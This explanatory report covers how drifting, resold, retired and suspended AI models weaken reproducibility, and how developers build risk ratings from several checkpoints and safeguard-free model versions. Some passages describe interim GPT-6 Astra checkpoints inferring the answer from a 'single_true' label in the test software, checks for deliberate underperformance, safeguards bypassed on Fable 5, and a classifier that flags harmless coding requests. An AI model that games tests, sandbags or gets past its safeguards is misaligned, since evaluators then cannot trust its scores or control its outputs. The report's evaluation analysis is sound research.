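The problem became widely known in July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. On 500 questions asking whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The June GPT-4 skipped the step-by-step reasoning despite being prompted to do it, and GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four.

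On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks. The June snapshot also answered 5% of sensitive questions directly, down from 21%, and scored about two points higher on visual puzzles.

### A change of habit or a loss of ability?

Many readers of the study concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They pointed out that all 500 numbers the study tested were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". The March snapshot's long answers listed possible divisors but usually did not do the division. They concluded that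 the model's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the study suggested a loss of capability.

They probably went slightly too far in calling all the snapshots equally bad, because they had left out every composite with a factor below 30. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026), a letter to a medical journal, cites a smaller fall for the same two snapshots, from 84% to 51%. These figures apparently come from a later version of the study with equal numbers of primes and composites. If the March snapshot still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right too. So it could probably identify the easy composites, while the June snapshot labelled nearly every number composite.

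Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a business whose software relied on the March snapshot's behavior would have had a real problem whether or not the model had lost an ability. But a claim that a model has lost an ability needs more evidence than one prompt that stopped working. The tester should try other prompts and use questions that don't all have the same answer.

### Does a host serve the published weights?

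Chen and colleagues could request each snapshot by name, but they had to trust OpenAI to serve the right one. When a model's weights are public, a user can check whether a host is serving the right model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, run the published weights themselves, send the same prompts to a hosting company, and compare the answers.

Even one model gives varying answers to the same prompt, so the test has to separate ordinary variation from a real difference. It measures agreement by counting the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character, and then calculates:

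D = agreement within the reference set + agreement within the host's set − 2 × agreement between the sets

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose that, on average, two reference answers agree at 12 positions, two of the host's answers agree at 14, and a reference answer and a host answer agree at 10. Then D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be near zero.

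To check whether a D of 6 is too large to be luck, the tester can shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate D. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often chance alone produces a value that large. In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization.

Gao and colleagues used it in summer 2024 on 31 *endpoints*, each one model offered by one host. All served versions of Meta's Llama, and auditing an endpoint usually cost well under a dollar.

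| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The researchers set the test to give a false alarm at most 1% of the time, so chance is a very poor explanation for 11 differences in 31. The test can't show what a host changed, or whether the change made the model worse. Perplexity's answers, for instance, looked less varied than the original model's. A pass is also weaker evidence than it seems. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

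A dishonest host could evade such a test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test did no better than chance when the host used a quantized model for only a fifth of requests. Ordinary benchmarks were little help, since quantizing Llama 3 70B lowered its MMLU score only from 78.2% to 77.8%. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses the mixing of models by estimating what share of requests went to a substitute.

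Cai and colleagues think the most reliable way to verify which software and weights are running is to use secure hardware that can certify them. In their trial, this hardware reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy load. But the host has to install it, and someone has to publish a fingerprint of the correct weights.

### Watching for changes over time

Outsiders have no reference weights for a closed model such as GPT-4, but they can compare its output this month with its output last month. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this by sending the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compare averages over several requests. They could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one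 endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. At six of those providers, they found 36 likely changes in a combined 31 years of endpoint monitoring, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. Some may have been changes to hardware or software rather than weights. At that rate, a researcher should expect some endpoints to change during a year-long project.

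One way to detect changes in a hosted model relies on token probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a cheap test for services that return only text. Neither method can show that a closed model matched its system card to begin with.

### Papers that used resold models

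The risk is greater when researchers buy access from an unofficial reseller, often because the official service is expensive or unavailable in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these services, which they call shadow APIs, in the code of 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

The team tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven failed an identity check based on their answers to specially designed questions, and three more differed substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical questions through Google's own API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Harmfulness scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the official model's, so a safety study could make the named model look either more dangerous or safer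 than it was.

The 187 papers may still be right, because the team tested only three services, and a service that failed the check may have supplied the right model earlier. But readers of those papers can't find out whether it did, and four of the 17 services have since shut down.

### Unrecorded versions and retired models

Even with official access, a later researcher needs to know which version the original study used. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and appeared to provide complete code and data. The team could run five of these and could not fully reproduce the results of any.

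In one study, GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. Fifteen repeats of the test with the June 2023 snapshot gave about 46% to 55%. The first study didn't specify a snapshot, so the gap could come from different weights or from something else in the setup.

Missing files were the most common obstacle to reproducing the 18 studies, and at least four studies relied on models that OpenAI had retired. Ten didn't specify the exact model snapshot in their code. The team found no link between recording the snapshot and successful reproduction, but only five studies could be run, which is far too few to detect one.

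Reporting is similarly incomplete in other fields. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* found that 33 of 43 studies gave an exact model or version, but only eight gave a date of access. In *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of language-testing research, 14 of 52 studies named only "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4".

A precise version name is not enough to make a result reproducible once the company retires the model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 months after releasing it, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared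 after its retirement. The study excluded papers that identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are even harder to reproduce.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable without warning, whereas researchers can usually plan for a model's retirement. On 12 June 2026, three days after the two models were released, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer.

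The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker public models could find the same flaws. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. Bove (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

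For nearly three weeks, ordinary customers could not repeat any result from Fable 5. It returned with a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A researcher who ran half a coding benchmark on 11 June and the other half on 2 July would have combined two configurations in one score.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
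| Dated version name | Others can request the same snapshot while it is on sale | The provider can still change filters or other settings |
| Notice before retirement | Researchers can finish or repeat their runs | It doesn't help after the deadline or in a sudden suspension |
| Archived weights | Others can rerun the model years later | For a closed model, only the company can run them |
| Saved outputs | Others can regrade the answers and look for errors | Nobody can ask the model new questions |
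| Open-weight replication | Others can test the method on a model they can keep | It doesn't confirm the closed model's score |

The dispute about prime numbers shows why saved outputs and continued access are both useful. Chen and colleagues published the models' answers, which let Narayanan and Kapoor see that GPT-4 listed possible divisors without doing the division. But they could test the models on composite numbers only because OpenAI still offered both snapshots.

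Notice periods have probably improved since 2023, when Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months. By mid-July 2026, OpenAI had announced that it would retire GPT-5 on 11 December, which gave researchers almost five months' notice. That is enough time to repeat an experiment, but peer review can take longer.

The easiest remedy for researchers is to save every prompt and answer, since this needs no cooperation from the provider and the records remain usable after a suspension. Researchers should also repeat the main experiment on an open-weight model where possible. Downloading the weights and keeping a copy is safer than using a hosting company, since 11 of the 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights.

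### What journals and conferences ask for

Much of the pressure on authors comes from reporting guidelines and checklists, which don't bind anyone until a journal or conference adopts them. In software engineering, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) states that authors must report the exact model or tool version, the settings and the date of the study, and should report any quantization. Medicine has two checklists, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM. Adherence is uneven, and *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found that radiology papers often gave too little detail about the models they used.

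In September 2026, Wolfrath and colleagues were still urging journals to require exact model version names, just as clinical studies must report a drug's lot number. They also want publishers to add a standard field for the version and date of use, so that readers can find the papers affected when a model is retired.

Some conferences award badges to papers that share their code and data. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that these programmes require the API version, the access date, sample logs and at least one open-source model for comparison. Conferences would also need to check compliance more strictly. When Angermeir and colleagues examined papers whose materials had earned a "reusable" badge, half no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

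Poor records also affect later reviews that pool many studies. Zhang's letter criticised a review of mental-health research for not addressing that "GPT-4" had covered several snapshots. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, agreed that one label can cover different versions, but said they had recorded versions and evaluation dates and grouped the models as closely as they could. Their precision was limited by what the original papers had reported.

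## The o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 system cards: risk ratings drawn from several checkpoints

Developers face a similar labelling problem when they rate how dangerous a model is, because they may have results from several checkpoints by launch day but must publish one rating under one name. For o1, released in December 2024, OpenAI took its risk ratings from an earlier checkpoint and argued that the later changes were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested many checkpoints and often used the highest score among them in its tests for dangerous abilities.

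### Why o1 looked weaker than its own preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. When the full o1 came out on 5 December, readers of its system card noticed that it often scored below o1-preview. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel guessed that OpenAI had quantized the new model too heavily or made it think for less time.

Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes a simpler explanation from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. According to Roon, OpenAI had run its Preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Roon wrote that the released o1 was "better than the preview in every meaningful way", and that OpenAI now had to write more of these cards because progress was rapid. Roon also said the Preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model was not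 dangerous rather than to showcase its abilities.

A version of the card that OpenAI posted later that month lists two checkpoints, a near-final one and the 5 December release. OpenAI ran its ordinary safety tests, such as those for refusals and hallucinations, on the release. It used the near-final checkpoint for the Preparedness tests and for red-teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI argued that the near-final checkpoint's results still applied to the release because the base model was the same and later post-training had only improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats.

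Mowshowitz wrote before this clarification and assumed that nearly all of OpenAI's own results came from another checkpoint. That was too pessimistic, but the risk ratings did come from another checkpoint. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Mowshowitz asked the company on 11 December which results described the released model, and had received no substantive reply two days later.

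Roon is right about the purpose of the tests but draws the wrong conclusion from it. To certify that a model is not dangerous, a developer needs to test something at least as capable as the release.

Weak instruction-following probably lowered scores a lot in some of these tests. The research nonprofit METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures in its tests were likely spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Mowshowitz assumed that METR had the final o1, but OpenAI's list suggests that it had the near-final checkpoint. If so, OpenAI was working on a weakness that had lowered METR's score during the last weeks of training.

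### When a small change is small enough

A low risk rating can carry over from one checkpoint to the next if

earlier score + largest plausible gain < capability threshold

OpenAI gave a reason to expect a small gain on some tests. A few weeks of post-training on the same base model are unlikely to teach it much new virology, so its score on multiple-choice biology questions should barely move. Scores on long tasks can change more, because one badly formatted command can ruin an attempt. If a hacking task takes 30 commands and the model has an independent 97% chance of formatting each correctly, it formats all 30 correctly 40% of the time. If post-training raises the 97% to 99%, that figure rises to 74%, even though the model has learned nothing new about hacking.

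Scores from both checkpoints would be the best evidence that the later one gained little capability. Inexpensive automated tests are enough if they resemble the expensive ones and scores on them can still rise. The developer also has to show that it elicited the earlier checkpoint's abilities well. Otherwise, a later improvement in following instructions could unlock an ability that the earlier checkpoint already had.

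OpenAI has also applied results from one effort setting to another. Mowshowitz complained that the o1 card didn't cover o1 pro, which spends more computation on each answer. In 2025 OpenAI judged its safety results for GPT-5's ordinary reasoning mode a strong proxy for the pro setting, which adds parallel computation, and did not repeat the tests. Both settings use the same model, so there is no later training to account for. But extra computation can solve harder problems, as o3's ARC runs showed, so using the ordinary mode as a proxy is more convincing for refusals than for dangerous abilities.

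Refusals can also change quickly because developers act on what testers find. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asks a model to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. An early variant, tested with the outside filters off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with all production safeguards had refused throughout, so the change probably mattered little to ordinary users. But anyone who applied the first result to the launched model would have badly misjudged how often the model itself refused.

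### Anthropic counts the highest score

Anthropic tested several Opus 4.6 snapshots with full safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Some did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work. For each automated test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot.

Unlike its risk ratings, the product benchmarks in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card come from the final snapshot. Most are averages of five runs at maximum effort, and Anthropic kept to that setting even when it lowered the reported score. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort and 62.7% at high effort. The main table lists 59.5%, and a footnote gives 62.7%. OpenAI later reported GPT-6 Astra's highest score at any effort level, and under that rule the table would have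 listed 62.7%.

A snapshot that no customer can use can still matter to a risk rating. If it has a dangerous ability, a skilled misuser may be able to bring out that ability in the final model with better prompts or a little extra training. A low score from the final snapshot may also reflect a refusal or an unlucky run. The company still holds the other snapshots, and someone could steal them.

Anthropic looked for refusals and deliberate underperformance too. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of the check, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from four snapshots, of which two were partly trained, one was final and one was helpful-only. If each supplied the same number, only 250 transcripts were from the model that Anthropic released, so the check could easily have missed a rare problem in that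 model.

None of these reasons applies to advertising. Customers can't use a discarded snapshot, and the best scores may not all come from the same snapshot. If one scored 70 in biology and 50 in hacking, and another scored 55 and 65, the highest scores are 70 and 65, but Anthropic never had a model with both.

### A threshold between two checkpoints

Suppose a company requires extra protection for any model that solves at least 60 of 100 dangerous tasks. It tests a checkpoint one month before launch and could also test the released model. The table shows the model's rating under three rules.

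| Rule | Earlier checkpoint 57, release 63 | Earlier checkpoint 63, release 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over the earlier score | Below threshold | Above threshold |
| Use only the release | Above threshold | Below threshold |
| Use the highest score | Above threshold | Above threshold |

In the middle column, the company misses a danger if it assumes the last month changed little. In the right-hand column, it adds protection because of the highest score, even though the release's own score would not require that protection.

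The company may not have time to repeat the full test. Suppose quick tests on both checkpoints suggest that the last month added two points, and at most five. The low rating would then carry over if the earlier checkpoint scored 50, because the later one would score at most 55, but not if the earlier one scored 57, because the later one could score 62.

Chance also affects the result. Suppose the threshold is 60, every snapshot would average 58 over many runs, and each measured score has a standard error of two points. One snapshot has a 16% chance of scoring 60 or more. If the company tests six and takes the highest score, the chance rises to 65%. If every snapshot would instead average 62, a single snapshot would score below the threshold 16% of the time, but all six would almost never do so together. These figures assume independent errors. In practice the snapshots are tested on the same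 questions, so testing more of them has a smaller effect.

A false alarm leads the company to run more tests or add unnecessary safeguards, whereas a miss could lead it to release a dangerous model without protection. The highest score from any checkpoint is therefore a sensible choice for a risk rating, even though it is usually a little too high.

### How close Opus 4.6 came

Several real scores were very near Anthropic's thresholds for individual tests.

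| Test | Opus 4.6 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Virus-acquisition task (influenza), best of five | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| Internal AI research tasks, weighted average | 0.6124 | 0.6 |
| Hard SWE-bench problems, average solved out of 45 | 21.24 | 22.5 |

The influenza score was below those of two older models, Opus 4.5 (0.845) and Sonnet 4.5 (0.89), even though Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model. So the test's noise is probably at least several hundredths, and a 0.01 distance from the threshold means almost nothing. In its written results, Anthropic doesn't name the snapshot that scored 0.79 or give the final snapshot's score.

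That result had little practical effect, because Anthropic was already applying the protections linked to that threshold, which are those of AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic still had to decide whether Opus 4.6 needed the Level 4 protections. Crossing one test's threshold doesn't settle this, because most of the tests are "rule-out" tests, where a low score shows that the model lacks an ability but a high score means only that the test can't rule it out. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision from all the evidence.

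Taking the highest score across checkpoints can also reward cheating. In one of the GPT-6 Astra tests, a model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints worked out the number from a label in the test's software containing "single_true". Astra itself scored 0%. A company that automatically published the best checkpoint's score might have published an inflated one, so someone has to read the transcripts behind the highest score.

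### The Opus 4.6 rating also relied on an earlier snapshot

By the time of Opus 4.6, most of Anthropic's automated biology tests had become so easy that they could no longer rule out level 4, which concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company relied mainly on expert red-teaming and on uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model's help. Both take much longer than automated tests, and Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot.

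For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic had to argue that results from an earlier snapshot carried over to the released model. It compared the two versions' automated test scores and concluded that their dangerous abilities were comparable. This is better evidence than OpenAI gave for o1, because it includes measurements of both versions. But many of the tests had become too easy, so both snapshots could score near the top even if one were considerably better at harder work.

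The virology trial is more reassuring. PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders checked for 18 possible critical failures. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. Anthropic would have stopped treating the trial as evidence against level 4 only if the average had dropped below 1.8, so the last stretch of training would have had to eliminate almost three-quarters of the failures. Anthropic had lowered this threshold from 4.5 after consulting experts, but 6.6 is well above both.

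Comparisons with older models are harder to interpret. Experts using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, but they had four days while the Opus 4.6 group had three. The extra day could explain the whole difference, so the trial doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful.

For autonomous AI research, the corresponding threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated thresholds, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Three thought the model could probably replace such a researcher after three months of improvements to its tools, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five, found that they had misread the threshold or were less optimistic on reflection, and concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met it. That may be correct, but the company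 should have questioned some of the other 11 as closely, since they could have misread the threshold too.

The harness was another source of doubt, because a company can choose the best of many snapshots and still underestimate all of them if its harness is poor. In a test of speeding up low-level code for AI chips, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard harness and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup.

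Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold, but it still published a sabotage risk report written to the standard required above that threshold. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, because when the margin is narrow, preparing for the higher rating is more useful than arguing over small differences between checkpoints' scores.

### What changed by late 2026

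In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI often gives results for both the released model and a helpful-only version. The helpful-only version scored lower than Astra at predicting how changes to a protein affect its function (0.35 against 0.40), but higher at predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42). OpenAI reported the higher result in its table for the protein test. Both models scored far below the indicative thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75, so the choice between them didn't affect whether the thresholds were reached.

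OpenAI's scoring rule changed the result on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra answered 63.3% of the questions correctly but refused many others. Counting every refusal as correct raised its score to 90%, above the 80% threshold. The true figure is probably in between, and OpenAI used 90% as a cautious upper bound.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, separates evidence of capability from evidence of refusal in at least one test. Anthropic used the helpful-only version to measure whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself, and the fully trained version to see whether it would refuse. xAI's 2025 results for Grok 4 Fast all came from one near-final checkpoint, so readers know the results describe the same version but have to trust that the final changes were harmless.

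OpenAI has documented updates much more clearly since o1. In August 2026 it released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while Codex kept the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* calls the old and new releases the July and August versions and gives the August release its own risk ratings. In October the company also published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to those two models.

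The November release shows why new ratings are worth the effort. In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Eleven weeks later it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anyone who assumed 6.2 was a minor update and carried over the old rating would have been wrong. The High rating also didn't cover every GPT-6.2 model, since the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed each threshold decision from those included only for information.

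### What company policies require

The safety policies behind the o1 and Opus 4.6 cards had rules for when to test again, but these were mainly designed to catch large advances. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in force when the company released o1, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. OpenAI also committed to testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. Anthropic's policy from October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

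Post-training in the final weeks before a launch would rarely trigger those numerical rules. OpenAI's broader promise covered the changes to o1, but the company decided for itself whether they were trivial. A more useful rule would depend on how close the earlier score was to the threshold. A model that scored ten points below it might need only a few quick tests after the last changes, while a model two points below should go through the full set again.

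OpenAI's policies on version testing also have to cover models before launch. Its framework requires safeguards for a model with Astra's hacking ability, even for internal use. After deciding that Astra might reach the Critical level, OpenAI encrypted its checkpoints, restricted access to them and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. It also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely as coding agents. A company that tested only the release candidate would have to make those decisions without evidence, so it needs results from early checkpoints even if it later repeats every test on the final one.

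## The FAR.AI study and gpt-oss: measuring a model without its safeguards

OpenAI could report Astra's scores both with and without refusals because it had a helpful-only version to test. In March 2025, few developers published both kinds of score. Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI reviewed what the leading companies had disclosed. Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't specify how often it still refused. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence and didn't specify which version it had tested. OpenAI disclosed the most, reporting both kinds of score in its o1 system card.

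The researchers argued that every developer should report both, because a refusal can hide an ability and a helpful-only score doesn't show what the public could get. Together, the two scores give four possible combinations:

| Ability without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | Implication for release |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Strong | Probably safe through an API or as open weights |
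| Not dangerous | Weak | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
| Dangerous | Strong | May be safe through a restricted API, but not as open weights, and the developer must guard against theft |
| Dangerous | Weak | Not safe in any form until the safeguards improve |

The ability score matters most for open weights, because people who download a model can retrain it until it stops refusing.

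### A chemistry test of four models

Bowen and colleagues tried their scheme on o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated each model's underlying knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of chemistry knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The questions are mild enough that the released models almost never refused them.

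To measure refusals, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone planning an attack might ask. They kept the 39 requests that a safety classifier marked as unsafe and used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
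| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The researchers then considered two possible limits on acceptable accuracy. If the limit were 60%, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, OpenAI could offer o1 through an API if it kept the weights secure, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as open weights. If the limit were 80%, all four models might be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's high compliance would be a warning about OpenAI's future models rather than a reason to withhold GPT-4o.

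Changing one number therefore turns GPT-4o from a model that nobody should release into one that is acceptable for now. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a later summary by the same researchers, calls the limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary. The study demonstrates a way to combine two scores, but doesn't show that GPT-4o, which was already in wide use, was too dangerous to sell.

The samples are also too small to support some comparisons. With 39 requests, 50% compliance means about 20 answers and 10–15% means four to six. GPT-4o clearly complied more often than the others, but the differences among the other three are too small to rank them. Claude's 55% accuracy is only about two standard errors below the 60% limit, so it is also uncertain whether Claude belongs on the safer side.

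The accuracy figures are lower bounds on the models' knowledge of chemistry. They come from the released versions, and any remaining effect of the safeguards could only have lowered the scores. Better prompts or tools might also have raised them. But picking the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, so a high score is weak evidence of practical danger.

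Because the weights of Meta's Llama 3 models are public, the researchers could check their shortcut by comparing five of these models with helpful-only versions. Multiple-choice accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, while refusals of openly harmful requests fell from 69–99% to 6% or less. So for multiple-choice questions like these, the released version is a good stand-in for the helpful-only one.

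Once the Llama models had mostly stopped refusing the open-ended requests, the share they answered correctly rose for one model, stayed the same for another and fell for three. Bowen and colleagues put little trust in these figures because the automated grader was sometimes inconsistent. Still, a model that complies with a dangerous request may give a useless answer.

### Two objections to reporting both scores

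One objection is that a developer needs only one convincing argument that its model is safe, either that the model lacks dangerous abilities even without safeguards or that the safeguarded model reliably refuses harmful requests. After that, more tests would cost money without changing the decision.

Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also inform later decisions. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the same safeguards are likely to work on a more capable one. Capability scores for a model that reliably refuses harmful requests help companies and governments prepare for when someone gets past the safeguards.

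The reply is stronger for developers that rely on refusals. They need the ability score immediately, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards and the score indicates how much harm those people could do when they succeed. If a model can't do anything dangerous, it is safe to release without knowing its refusal rate, though measuring that rate is useful preparation for the next model.

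Another objection is that a helpful-only version is a security risk. A company may have to build it outside its usual training process, and anyone who stole it would have a model that never refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer briefly that strict security and restricted access can deal with this risk.

They could have made a stronger argument from their own Llama results. Someone who steals the released weights can also remove the refusals, so the helpful-only copy adds fairly little to the danger of theft. It adds more to the danger of misuse by employees, who wouldn't have to alter it first. That risk is a good reason to limit who can run the helpful-only version, but not to avoid making one.

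### When the helpful-only version scores lower

A helpful-only version sometimes does worse than the released one. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, from January 2025, gives results for ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored 23% with its safeguards and 18% without them.

That gap is about five questions out of 108, which could be chance. There was a larger reversal on a simple task, looking up a published virus sequence in an online database. The safeguarded o1-preview succeeded 100% of the time, and its helpful-only version 0%. Both versions of o1 succeeded 83% of the time. Since the task requires little knowledge, the helpful-only o1-preview probably had trouble using the tools.

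Other results in the same card show the opposite. When o3-mini had to order DNA through a web browser, the helpful-only version succeeded 92% of the time and the safeguarded version never did, presumably because it refused. A company that tested only one version would have underestimated either the model's danger or its skill. The cautious approach is to test both and use the higher score, as OpenAI later did in Astra's protein test.

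Developers can also check whether a helpful-only version has lost ability by running both versions on harmless tests. On a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, the two versions of o3-mini scored within one percentage point of each other in every language. If the ProtocolQA gap is real, a general-knowledge test isn't enough. A better check would use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, including long tasks with tools.

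The harness can affect a model's score more than refusals do. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools and 39% with a simpler harness. The higher score came from a slightly different, non-final checkpoint, so the tools may not account for the whole 22-point gap.

### gpt-oss: testing the worst version others could make

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI can't add safeguards or withdraw access after such a release. Refusal tests on the released version therefore give little assurance about what a determined attacker could do with it.

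OpenAI instead tried to estimate how dangerous a version of the larger gpt-oss model someone else could make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They made a helpful-only version, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI kept all of these private.

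Scores on one biology test depended heavily on which version of the model was tested. On long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and the version with extra biology training did better than the experts.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the worst version of gpt-oss would reach its High threshold. In biology, reaching High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the model with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for hacking, since the ordinary version refused only 0.7% of the time there.

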